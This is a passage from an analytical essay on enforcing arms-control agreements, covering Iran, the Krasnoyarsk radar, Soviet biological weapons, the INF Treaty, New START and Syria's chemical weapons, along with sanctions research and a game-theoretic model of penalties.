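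The reported enrichment limit would be a large American concession. The White House called its opposition to Iranian enrichment a "red line" in April 2026, and in May Trump was willing to consider a 20-year suspension (Weiss, 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). The money would be Iran's own, since most of its frozen funds are oil payments it could not collect after the United States left the JCPOA.

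The two governments also disagree about who should move first. Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, including sanctions relief and war reparations, according to *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Washington wanted any initial talks to cover nuclear issues. On 12 November Trump suggested he did not need a deal. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks were still possible based on the June memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The blockade continued, and an Iranian naval commander said the strait was still closed.

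### What force has achieved

The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three operating enrichment plants, something sanctions had never done. Iran is not known to have built a bomb since. Supporters of the strikes can also argue that waiting was dangerous, because Iran already had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure.

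Much of that material probably survived. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, enough for at least four weapons by the same measure. To use it in the usual way, Iran would still need working centrifuges, and nobody outside the country knows how many it has. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and measure its uranium under the JCPOA, but after two bombing campaigns they can do neither. The best terms reported in November would restore the 2015 enrichment limit.

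The case for force will look much stronger if inspectors eventually find that the uranium is still buried at Isfahan and that Iran has no working centrifuges. If they find that the new Isfahan plant has been running, the strikes will have destroyed the sites inspectors could monitor and left Iran with an unmonitored plant.

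## What can be done about great powers and the states they protect? The Soviet Union, Russia and Syria

The United States could bomb and blockade Iran because Iran had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, which Russia inherited. Moscow could also veto any Security Council penalty against itself or an ally such as Syria. Governments that wanted Moscow or Damascus to comply had to act alone or in small groups, for example by refusing to sign new treaties, building their own weapons or publishing evidence.

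### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

American intelligence discovered the illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983, while it was under construction. One of its two main buildings was 270 feet high and 500 feet long. The ABM Treaty required such radars to be on the country's periphery and face outward, but this one stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

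The location mattered because such radars take so long to build. Koch and colleagues explain that the Soviet Union could have secretly stockpiled launchers and interceptors for a national missile defence and deployed them fairly quickly. A large radar took five to seven years to build, in full view of satellites, so the treaty's negotiators treated these radars as early notice of a banned defence. American officials disagreed about this radar's purpose. Some in the Defense Department thought the site was ideal for directing interceptors, while the CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar closed the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage.

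Former Soviet officials say that the site was chosen because of cost. A legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, stood on permafrost and had poor transport links. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards the cheaper site. By these officials' account, the Soviet government knew that this site violated the treaty and expected the United States to find the radar (in Iklé's terms, a p close to 1), but thought Washington would treat it as a technicality (a low r).

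Soviet diplomats first claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was hard to believe, since it faced the horizon and could not scan overhead. The two countries' joint commission made no progress, and from 1985 foreign ministers and heads of government took over. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that March, tried several compromises before giving way.

| Date | Soviet offer |
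|---|---|
| From October 1985 | Stop building if the United States stops work on its radars in Greenland and England |
| 1988 | Remove the equipment but keep the buildings, if neither side leaves the ABM Treaty for an agreed period |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international centre for space research |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar without conditions |

The United States rejected anything short of dismantling the radar. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said the United States could not conclude START, or an agreement on space and missile defence, while the radar existed. It also threatened to declare a material breach. The office of the defense secretary wanted that declaration as a step towards ending the ABM Treaty, but the State Department opposed it and President Ronald Reagan never made it.

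In private, American officials looked for a way to make the concession easier. A September 1988 memo by Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, set two tests for a settlement. The site must have no early-warning ability left, and rebuilding it must take as long as the 1972 negotiators had assumed. Both antennas and their buildings therefore had to go, though the power supply might stay. In return, the two governments could issue a statement of satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a Soviet official had already conceded privately that the radar was in the wrong place and asked for such wording. An ambassador quoted in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said Krasnoyarsk had become a matter of "face".

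On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. He said that removing it would open the way to a strategic arms agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He also implied that the military had misled the country's leaders for years. Koch and colleagues don't believe that claim, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo in November 1987 on how to bargain over the radar.

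Workers began dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar in May 1990. By then, the United States had quietly relaxed its condition for START to require only reasonable progress on dismantling. The American and Soviet presidents signed the treaty in July 1991. In April 1992, the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what remained of the radar into a furniture factory.

### Pressure or Gorbachev?

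Koch and colleagues credit American persistence most and Gorbachev second. But American pressure was narrower than that suggests. Reagan stopped observing the SALT II limits in 1986, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for future agreements, yet he signed the INF Treaty nine months later while the radar was still standing. START was the main agreement Washington continued to withhold.

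Withholding a treaty works only on a government that wants it. Suppose the radar was worth 3 to Soviet leaders and START was worth 10. They would give up the radar if they saw more than a 30% chance that the United States would refuse to sign START while the radar stood. The United States probably lowered their estimate of that chance by signing the INF Treaty. But leaders who valued START at only 2 would keep the radar even if they were certain of a refusal. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, which his predecessors had not made priorities. He learned from American pressure that he would have to give up the radar to get START, and he was willing to do so because START served his own plans.

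The Soviet biological weapons programme is a partial test of this explanation, because Gorbachev also faced American and British complaints about the programme but did not end it.

### The secret biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders approved a massive expansion of the work the treaty banned. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of which belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Several factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

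An American deception may have given Soviet officials an excuse for cheating. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, a double agent run by the FBI and the US Army told Soviet intelligence that it was secretly continuing its programme. The operation was stopped in mid-1971. Leitenberg found no reference to the deception in the Soviet leadership documents he obtained and concluded that it had not affected the decision to cheat.

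The first important defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who fled to Britain in October 1989. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Gorbachev and Shevardnadze continued to deny that the programme existed. But a deputy foreign minister admitted to the Biopreparat official who brought him the Soviet reply that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation from the University of Maryland's CISSM (2013).

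American and British leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as 15 times by July 1991. They did so quietly, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was losing control of Eastern Europe and facing food shortages at home. They also did not make the START treaty conditional on ending the programme, and President George H. W. Bush signed the treaty while the programme was still running.

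A reforming leader was therefore not enough by himself. The United States made a public demand over the Krasnoyarsk radar and withheld a treaty until the Soviet Union began to meet that demand. It did neither over biological weapons. But the cases also differ in other ways. Satellites could confirm that the radar was gone, while scientists could clean a laboratory before visitors arrived. Gorbachev was also much weaker in 1990 and 1991 than in 1989, and military officials habitually lied to him.

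Even before Pasechnik defected, the Politburo had begun discussing the destruction of its biological weapons stockpile, in November 1986, because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The defence ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained delays. Destruction apparently started only in 1989, and research continued.

### The trilateral process

In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that months of negotiation had given the institutes time to prepare. At one, officials used false quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of test chambers. At another, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them.

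Russian president Boris Yeltsin banned the programme by decree in April 1992. He promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but never did. After another defector reported that work was continuing, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into a joint statement that September. In the statement, reproduced in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia said it had ended offensive research and accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups on visits "on a reciprocal basis".

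Reciprocity helped to wreck the process. British and American teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. At three of them they found signs of past weapons work, such as large production lines in hardened buildings. Russian teams then visited three American sites and one British one. Two of these belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the American drug industry's anger over the visits contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that in December of that year the American delegation proposed ending the protocol talks altogether, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close.

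Russian negotiators demanded agreement on detailed rules and definitions before they would open any military site, and asked for access to American military laboratories overseas. Leitenberg blames them for the failure of the talks. Kelly also blames a lack of resolve on all sides, and notes that the process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 that the United States never answered. Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

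### Paying a violator to disarm

The United States was paying for Russian disarmament throughout this dispute. A 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar set up what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. By July 2002 it had helped deactivate 5,970 nuclear warheads and eliminate 1,269 missiles, 97 bombers and 24 submarines, according to US government figures cited by the environmental group Bellona.

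Congress had made the threat reduction money conditional on the president certifying each year that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. President Bill Clinton always did so, although his officials had doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons. In 2002 President George W. Bush refused, which blocked new projects (Bleek 2002, *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance*). But his administration was already asking Congress for permission to waive the condition. A waiver in August released more than $300 million (Boyd 2002, *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*), and in November Congress allowed waivers for three more years (Kucia 2002, *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*).

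Senator Jesse Helms objected that American aid freed Russian money for illegal weapons. How much money the aid freed depends on what Russia would have spent on disarmament without it. If Russia would have paid for $40 of the work covered by every $100 in aid, the aid freed $40 for other purposes and bought $60 of extra disarmament. If Russia would have paid nothing, the whole $100 bought extra disarmament. Russia's parliament gave no money for destroying chemical weapons until 2001, according to CISSM, so the second case is probably closer to the truth for much of the 1990s.

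According to Leitenberg, American and European conversion aid also gave outsiders access to the civilian institutes and assurance that the institutes had turned to legitimate work. Kelly gives these projects less credit because they rarely revealed much about the old programme or proved that Russia now complied. Cutting the aid was a poor penalty in any case, since Washington wanted the warheads and submarines destroyed at least as much as Moscow did.

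### The INF Treaty: a proportionate response or exit?

When the United States formally accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, some members of Congress and outside experts wanted to retaliate by leaving the INF Treaty or another arms agreement. In *How to Respond to Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Acton (2014) argued for a proportionate response that would cancel Russia's gain and keep the treaty. He wrote that leaving would be "doing Moscow a big favor", because Moscow disliked the treaty and the United States could already fire missiles of similar range from ships and aircraft.

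Acton proposed giving Russia about six months to correct the violation. If it did not, the United States would test JLENS in Eastern Europe. JLENS was a system of tethered airships with radars that could detect cruise missiles. If Russia deployed its missile, the United States could keep the airships there and add more air defences. The plan would have reduced T, the gain from cheating, at little risk to the treaty, but it relied on an unproven system. In October 2015 one of the airships broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, trailing a cable that knocked out power lines, and the US Army later ended the programme.

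Thomas Moore, a former Republican Senate aide, wanted a tougher policy but agreed that leaving the INF Treaty at that point would benefit only Russia. In War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, he recalled that the United States put new missiles in Europe in the 1980s while it negotiated over the Soviet SS-20, and that under the resulting treaty the Soviet Union removed four warheads for every American one. The SS-20 had not violated any ban on such missiles, however, so this history is better evidence of how to get a new agreement than of how to restore a broken one. Moore also doubted that Krasnoyarsk was a useful precedent, because Moscow had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than Washington did, and it was unclear whether Russia wanted the INF Treaty at all.

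For three years the American response was mostly diplomatic. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research on a ground-launched missile of its own, which the treaty permitted as long as the United States did not test one. A year later the NATO allies publicly agreed that Russia was in violation, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. It then gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty had banned.

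Russia did not return to compliance under any of this pressure before the treaty ended. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 it dropped its self-imposed limits on deploying such weapons. Krepon suspects that Russian generals had wanted to recover the missiles Gorbachev gave up, and that the American withdrawal let Russia share the blame. He admits that he is speculating, but the outcome fits Acton's prediction. Withdrawal had a separate advantage for the United States, because the treaty had never restrained China.

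### New START

Acton also warned against retaliating through New START, because Russia might respond by suspending inspections and data exchanges. He pointed out that the United States needed them more than Russia did, since Russian analysts could learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers. Washington kept the two treaties separate, and in 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years.

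The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START treaty in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The State Department found Russia in noncompliance in January 2023. In February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded in kind, withholding data and notifications about its missiles and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

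This kind of response is legal, takes little effort and is easy to undo. In this case it was also weak, for the reason Acton had given, and Russia did not return to compliance. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. The two governments had not formally agreed to this when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry ended both the obligation Russia had been violating and the limits it said it was observing.

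### Syria's chemical weapons

Russia also used its position to protect an ally. On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government put the death toll at more than 1,400. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026) attributes Syria's agreement to pressure from Russia and the United States and to Syria's wish to avoid the strikes.

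Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that October and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared chemicals left the country by ship in June 2014, during the war. This was a large result, achieved without anyone having to carry out the threat. It depended on Russia, which wanted to prevent an American attack on its ally and had the influence to make President Bashar al-Assad accept the bargain.

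Syria's declaration was incomplete. It listed 26 sites, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press (2026). If all the suspected sites were real, Syria declared only about a fifth of the total. The share of its weapons that it hid may have been much smaller than four-fifths, because sites range from production plants to storerooms, and some of the suspicions may be wrong.

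Chemical attacks resumed in 2014, mostly with chlorine. States may keep chlorine for industry but may not use it as a weapon, so removing the declared stockpile could not prevent these attacks. Joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack that killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

The Security Council decided in September 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria violated its obligations, but choosing those measures required a new vote, which Russia could veto. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and later that year Russia blocked the renewal of the joint investigation. Under a rule like snapback, measures would have taken effect unless the Council voted to stop them, but Russia would hardly have accepted such a rule against its ally.

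The evidence that limited military strikes deter chemical attacks is weak. The United States responded to the Khan Shaykhun attack by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, but this did not stop chemical attacks. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to chemical weapons. Far fewer attacks were reported after that, but by then the government had recaptured the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for gas.

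Russia has no veto in the conference of OPCW members. In June 2018 the conference voted to let the agency identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several, including Douma. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this. Assad's government still did not correct its chemical weapons declaration.

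Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government, under Ahmad al-Sharaa, let inspectors into undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July its Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile. Sharaa had stronger reasons to cooperate than regaining Syria's vote at the OPCW. He had no reason to protect Assad's secrets, and he wanted Western help to rebuild the country. On 8 July the United States had said it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

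### Which levers worked without a council

| Lever | Where governments used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld agreement | START, over the Krasnoyarsk radar | The Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| Matching programme | American missile research and testing from 2017 | Russia kept its banned missile |
| Exposure | Soviet biological weapons; Syrian gas attacks | Yeltsin's admission, but no access to military laboratories; no admission from Assad |
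| Loss of status | Syria's OPCW voting rights | No change until the government fell |
| Threat of force | Syria in 2013 | Syria gave up its declared stockpile but hid other weapons |

Withholding an agreement has the best record, though that record rests on a single case. An enforcer can do it alone, and, like the sanctions on Iraq, it continues until someone decides to end it. But the enforcer also goes without the agreement's benefits while it waits, which helps to explain why Reagan signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. Withholding a new treaty gave Washington little leverage after 2014, because Russia did not strongly want one.

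Exposure was most useful when it gave a government a specific charge to answer. Everyone could see the radar, and the Soviet explanations for it failed one after another. On biological weapons, Western governments gave up much of this advantage by keeping Pasechnik's evidence private. Publishing it in 1990 might have forced an earlier admission or helped the hardliners who attempted a coup the following year. Records of how Soviet leaders expected to respond to publication would help show which was more likely.

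The Soviet Union removed the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Syria opened its hidden sites, after changes of leadership that outsiders had not arranged. Earlier pressure still affected what the new leaders did. The American demand over Krasnoyarsk was more than a year old when Gorbachev took office, and the OPCW had years of unanswered questions ready when Assad fell.

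## When violation leads to a new agreement instead of a penalty

The table below compares 15 violations by the six countries. Response time runs from a finding of noncompliance, or from discovery or public exposure if there was no finding, to the first penalty, threat of a penalty or new agreement. Protests alone do not count.

| Violation | Time to first response | Response | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
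| Germany: army over the limit, 1920 | 3 months | Threat of occupation | Penalty | Army cut by about the deadline |
| Germany: secret work with the Soviet army, 1926 | No response | None | Neither | Inspectors left on schedule |
| Germany: open rearmament, 1935 | 3 months | Anglo-German Naval Agreement | New deal | Germany renounced it in 1939 |
| Iraq: hidden weapons, 1991 | Sanctions already in force | Sanctions kept | Penalty | Weapons destroyed, many in secret |
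| Iraq: end of cooperation, 1998 | 2 months | Bombing | Penalty | No inspectors for almost four years |
| North Korea: refused inspections, 1993 | 2 months | Joint statement, loss of IAEA aid, Agreed Framework | Both | Plutonium freeze for eight years |
| North Korea: secret enrichment, 2002 | 2 months | Oil stopped, then 2005 joint statement | Both | Left the NPT and tested a device |
| North Korea: nuclear test, 2006 | Days | UN sanctions, then 2007 agreements | Both | Yongbyon partly disabled, then another test |
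| Iran: secret nuclear work, 2005 finding | 15 months | Sanctions, then 2015 deal | Both | Just over three years of compliance |
| Iran: undeclared material and broken limits, 2025 | 1 day | Air strikes and UN sanctions, then 2026 memorandum | Both | Memorandum collapsed within weeks |
| Soviet Union: Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 | About 3 years | SALT II limits dropped, START withheld | Penalty | Radar dismantled |
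| Soviet Union and Russia: biological weapons, 1989 | About 3 years | 1992 joint statement | New deal | Military laboratories stayed closed |
| Russia: banned cruise missile, 2014 | 3 years 5 months | Missile research, then withdrawal | Penalty | Russia kept the missile |
| Russia: refused New START inspections, 2023 | 5 months at most | Data and visas withheld | Penalty | Treaty expired in 2026 |
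| Syria: sarin attack, 2017 | Days | Missile strike | Penalty | Chemical attacks continued |

Of the 15 violations, seven (47%) led only to a penalty or the threat of one, two (13%) led only to a new agreement, five (33%) led to both, and one (7%) led to neither. In all five cases with both, a penalty came before the main agreement, so new agreements followed penalties more often than they replaced them.

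After three of the seven penalties, the violator took the main step the enforcers wanted: Germany cut its army, Iraq destroyed its weapons and the Soviet Union dismantled its radar. Some new agreements paused weapons programmes for a long time, but none ended one permanently. The three slowest responses all concerned Moscow. The fastest was Israel's 2025 attack, but it is weak evidence of how quickly enforcers react, because Israel must have planned it before the IAEA's finding.

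These shares are not general rates, because the six countries were selected for having violated agreements, most of them repeatedly. That selection leaves out any government that complied after one warning or never cheated because it feared a penalty. The shares also depend on how the cases are divided. Adding the delayed withdrawal from the Rhineland in 1925 and the cancelled food aid to North Korea in 2012 would raise the penalty-only share to nine in 17, or 53%.

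### The four-case comparison

Koch and colleagues asked the same 12 questions about Germany, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea up to 2009. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully in compliance. War settled the Iraqi case, the North Korean case remained open, and Germany's violations contributed to the outbreak of the Second World War.

They conclude that unequal stakes may matter most. In three of the cases, the violator generally cared more about keeping its weapons than the enforcers cared about removing them. The two sides were about equally determined over Krasnoyarsk, and the United States held out longer. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the best evidence of a government's determination is often its refusal to give in. Iraq also fits it poorly, since the United States and Britain cared enough to invade in 2003.

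Koch and colleagues also found that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat. Germany in the 1920s was a democracy, but its political leaders either sympathised with the army's evasions or were too weak to stop them. They also found that bilateral agreements are easier to enforce, because America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation and would probably not have held out for six years. That finding rests on a single success. The INF Treaty and New START were also bilateral, but American pressure did not restore compliance with either.

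They are less consistent about why the radar dispute ended well. They mostly credit American firmness, but in one answer they say the most important factor was probably the promise of better relations with the West. Firmness and that promise are hard to separate, because START, which Washington withheld as a penalty, became an inducement once Moscow could earn it.

Their sample has the same limit as the 15 episodes, as they partly acknowledge. An agreement that one party broke may still have restrained many others, but studying four violators cannot show how many.

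### Successful threats leave no sanctions to count

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains why sanctions look less effective than they are when judged only by the cases in which they were imposed. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a government that would rather concede than endure them does better to concede before they start. Most governments that end up under sanctions are therefore determined to resist or doubt the threat. Only five of the 116 cases in the standard dataset at the time had ended at the threat stage, and its compilers rated four of those five as complete successes. One of the five was the American threat against South Korea in 1975.

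Governments often make security threats in private, so Drezner studied 195 disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where American law makes officials threaten openly. The United States only threatened sanctions in 135 of these disputes, and it won significant concessions in 67% of them. In the 60 where it imposed sanctions, it won significant concessions in 42%. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and all seven rounds of sanctions failed.

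None of these disputes was about weapons, and governments change fishing rules more readily than they give up weapons. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including security disputes. If negotiated settlements count as successes, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46%) and imposed sanctions in 314 of 845 (37%). Threats again did better than imposed sanctions, but by a much smaller margin than in the disputes above. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi also found that, on a stricter definition of success, sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51% of cases, compared with 31% for sanctions by one country.

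The strongest evidence on nuclear weapons comes from *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), which analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions a credible threat. Since then, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat has deterred states that depend on American trade or protection from starting one. The only governments that have still started programmes have few ties to the United States, so sanctions hurt them least. According to a doctoral thesis by Miller (2014), a credible threat can still stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

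Counting only imposed sanctions can greatly understate how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose 30 governments would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them. The threat of sanctions deters 24, and imposed sanctions stop one of the other six. Imposed sanctions therefore succeed in one case out of six (17%), but the policy as a whole prevents or ends 25 programmes out of 30 (83%). Crediting the threat with every country that has no bomb would overstate its effect, because some of those countries never wanted one.

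Reviewers of Miller's later book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) broadly accept the argument about sanctions. One of them, Julia Macdonald, points out that exporting countries began restricting sales of nuclear technology in the same period, which makes the effects of the two policies hard to separate.

A threat of sanctions also loses force if a government expects them whatever it does, as happened in Iraq. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that American conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran has encouraged this expectation. To make future deals last, he proposes giving Congress a chance to vote against them at the start and using government export credits to deliver the promised benefits sooner.

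### Inducements and nuclear reversal

Inducements look more effective in studies of states that already had a programme. Rupal Mehta's dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, covers all nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007. Nearly three times as many states gave up such activity as kept their programmes. States that received political or military rewards were more likely to stop, while sanctions and military force may have made stopping less likely.

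Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, reached a similar result with data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012. She tested whether each policy led a state to cut back its programme or speed it up. Lasting commitments to cooperate worked best, and coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding a programme up. She argues that an offer of cooperation weakens a state's reason for wanting a bomb by making the other side look less dangerous, while a threat strengthens that reason. She counts even a small step away from a weapon as a reversal, which is a generous definition of success.

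Selection also affects these results. Mehta's model predicts that governments will threaten the states that want nuclear weapons most, and those states are the least likely to stop under any policy. Lasting cooperation, such as a defence pact, goes mainly to friendly states. Some of the apparent advantage of rewards may therefore come from which states receive them. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because they cannot fully capture how much a government wants a bomb.

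Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, recommends combining rewards with sanctions, backed by the possibility of military force. She also finds support for the idea that a change of leader affects whether inducements work, which fits the cases of Gorbachev and Rouhani. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* objects that the book records sanctions only as present or absent, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as cutting a whole industry off from world trade.

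Miller's and Mehta's findings are compatible. Threats may have most of their effect before a programme begins, and inducements may have more effect once a government has invested in one. If so, the 15 episodes in the table come from the stage at which penalties are least effective.

### Why enforcers forgive

Enforcers also have a reason to abandon penalties that they sincerely meant to impose. Under the payoffs from the deterrence condition, each side gets 3 a year when both comply and 1 when both violate. When only one side violates, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

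Suppose each side threatens to stop complying for good if the other cheats. After a violation, carrying out this threat gives each side a payoff of 1 a year, while forgiving gives each side 3. Both sides will be tempted to agree to start again, and a potential violator can foresee this. Both gain more from cancelling the mutual penalty when it is longer and harsher.

In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and separately Eric van Damme, published solutions to this problem. Their work leads to a renegotiation-proof penalty, which is one that the two sides will never both prefer to drop. After a violation, the violator must comply for one year while the other side does not, so the violator gets 0 that year and the other side gets 5. Then both comply again.

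Whether this works depends on the discount factor d:

- **Deterrence.** Cheating gains the violator 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses it 3 next year (0 instead of 3). It does not pay if 3d is at least 2, so d must be at least 2/3.
- **Acceptance.** A violator that refuses the penalty gets 1 this year instead of 0, but must then serve the penalty next year and lose 3. Refusing does not pay if 3d is at least 1, so d must be at least 1/3.
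- **No forgiveness.** The injured side gets 5 during the penalty and would get only 3 by forgiving, so it has no reason to let the violator off.

A one-sided penalty can also be shorter, because it takes 3 a year from the violator instead of 2. The table assumes that d is 0.9 and that the other side can always see whether the violator is serving the penalty.

| Chance of detecting the violation | Shortest penalty if both stop complying | Shortest penalty if the violator complies alone |
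|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 2 | 3 years | 2 years |
| 1 in 4 | 6 years | 4 years |
| 1 in 10 | No length is enough | No acceptable length is enough |

In the bottom row, a one-sided penalty would have to last 13 years, but the violator would refuse any penalty longer than 10. Better enforcement therefore cannot make up for very poor detection.

The historical cases partly fit this idea. In 1976 the Soviet Union had to hold back new submarines until it had dismantled its old launchers. The 2015 deal put Iran under limits and inspections that other NPT members did not face, although Iran also received sanctions relief. Russia never accepted anything comparable over its banned missile.

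The model leaves out two problems that matter for weapons. First, a government that fears attack may value a year of one-sided restraint far below 0. If it values that year at −20, refusing gains it 21 now and loses it 23 next year, which is worth 20.7 today, so it refuses. Saddam's fear of Iran and North Korea's fear of the United States could have had this effect. Second, the injured side gets 5 only if it benefits from doing what the treaty forbids. The United States did not want biological weapons, so permission to make them would have given it no reason to insist on the penalty. In such cases the violator would have to give up something else the injured side values, such as money or access for extra inspections.

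The economist Scott Barrett studied renegotiation-proof penalties in environmental treaties and found that they become harder to sustain as membership grows. A penalty severe enough to deter one state can hurt the many states imposing it so much that they would rather forgive the violation.

### Six conditions for the cycle

The cases and the model suggest six conditions that might turn a violation into an agreement-violation cycle:

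- **Unequal stakes.** The violator wants the weapon more than the enforcers want it gone.
- **Costly penalties.** Punishing the violator hurts the enforcers, so they have a reason to forgive.
- **A protector.** A state with a Security Council veto shields the violator, or the violator has a veto itself.
- **Easy restart.** The violator can resume its programme and offer to stop it again.
- **Unclear evidence.** Governments can disagree about whether a violation took place.
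- **No agreed response.** The enforcers have to negotiate with each other before they can act.

A condition that helps explain why new agreements follow some violations should be present in those cases and weaker or absent in cases where only penalties followed. The table lists three cases with new agreements first, then four with only penalties.

| Case | Unequal stakes | Costly penalties | Protector | Easy restart | Unclear evidence | No agreed response |
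|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Iran | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Germany, 1930s | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iraq | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Russia's cruise missile | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Syria after 2013 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

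The two groups differ most in how much harm the enforcer risked by punishing the violator. War in Korea could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, enforcement against Iran put oil supplies at risk, and Britain was unwilling to confront Germany. But Washington could keep sanctions on Iraq or withhold START with much less harm to itself. This fits the model's prediction that enforcers forgive when punishing hurts them.

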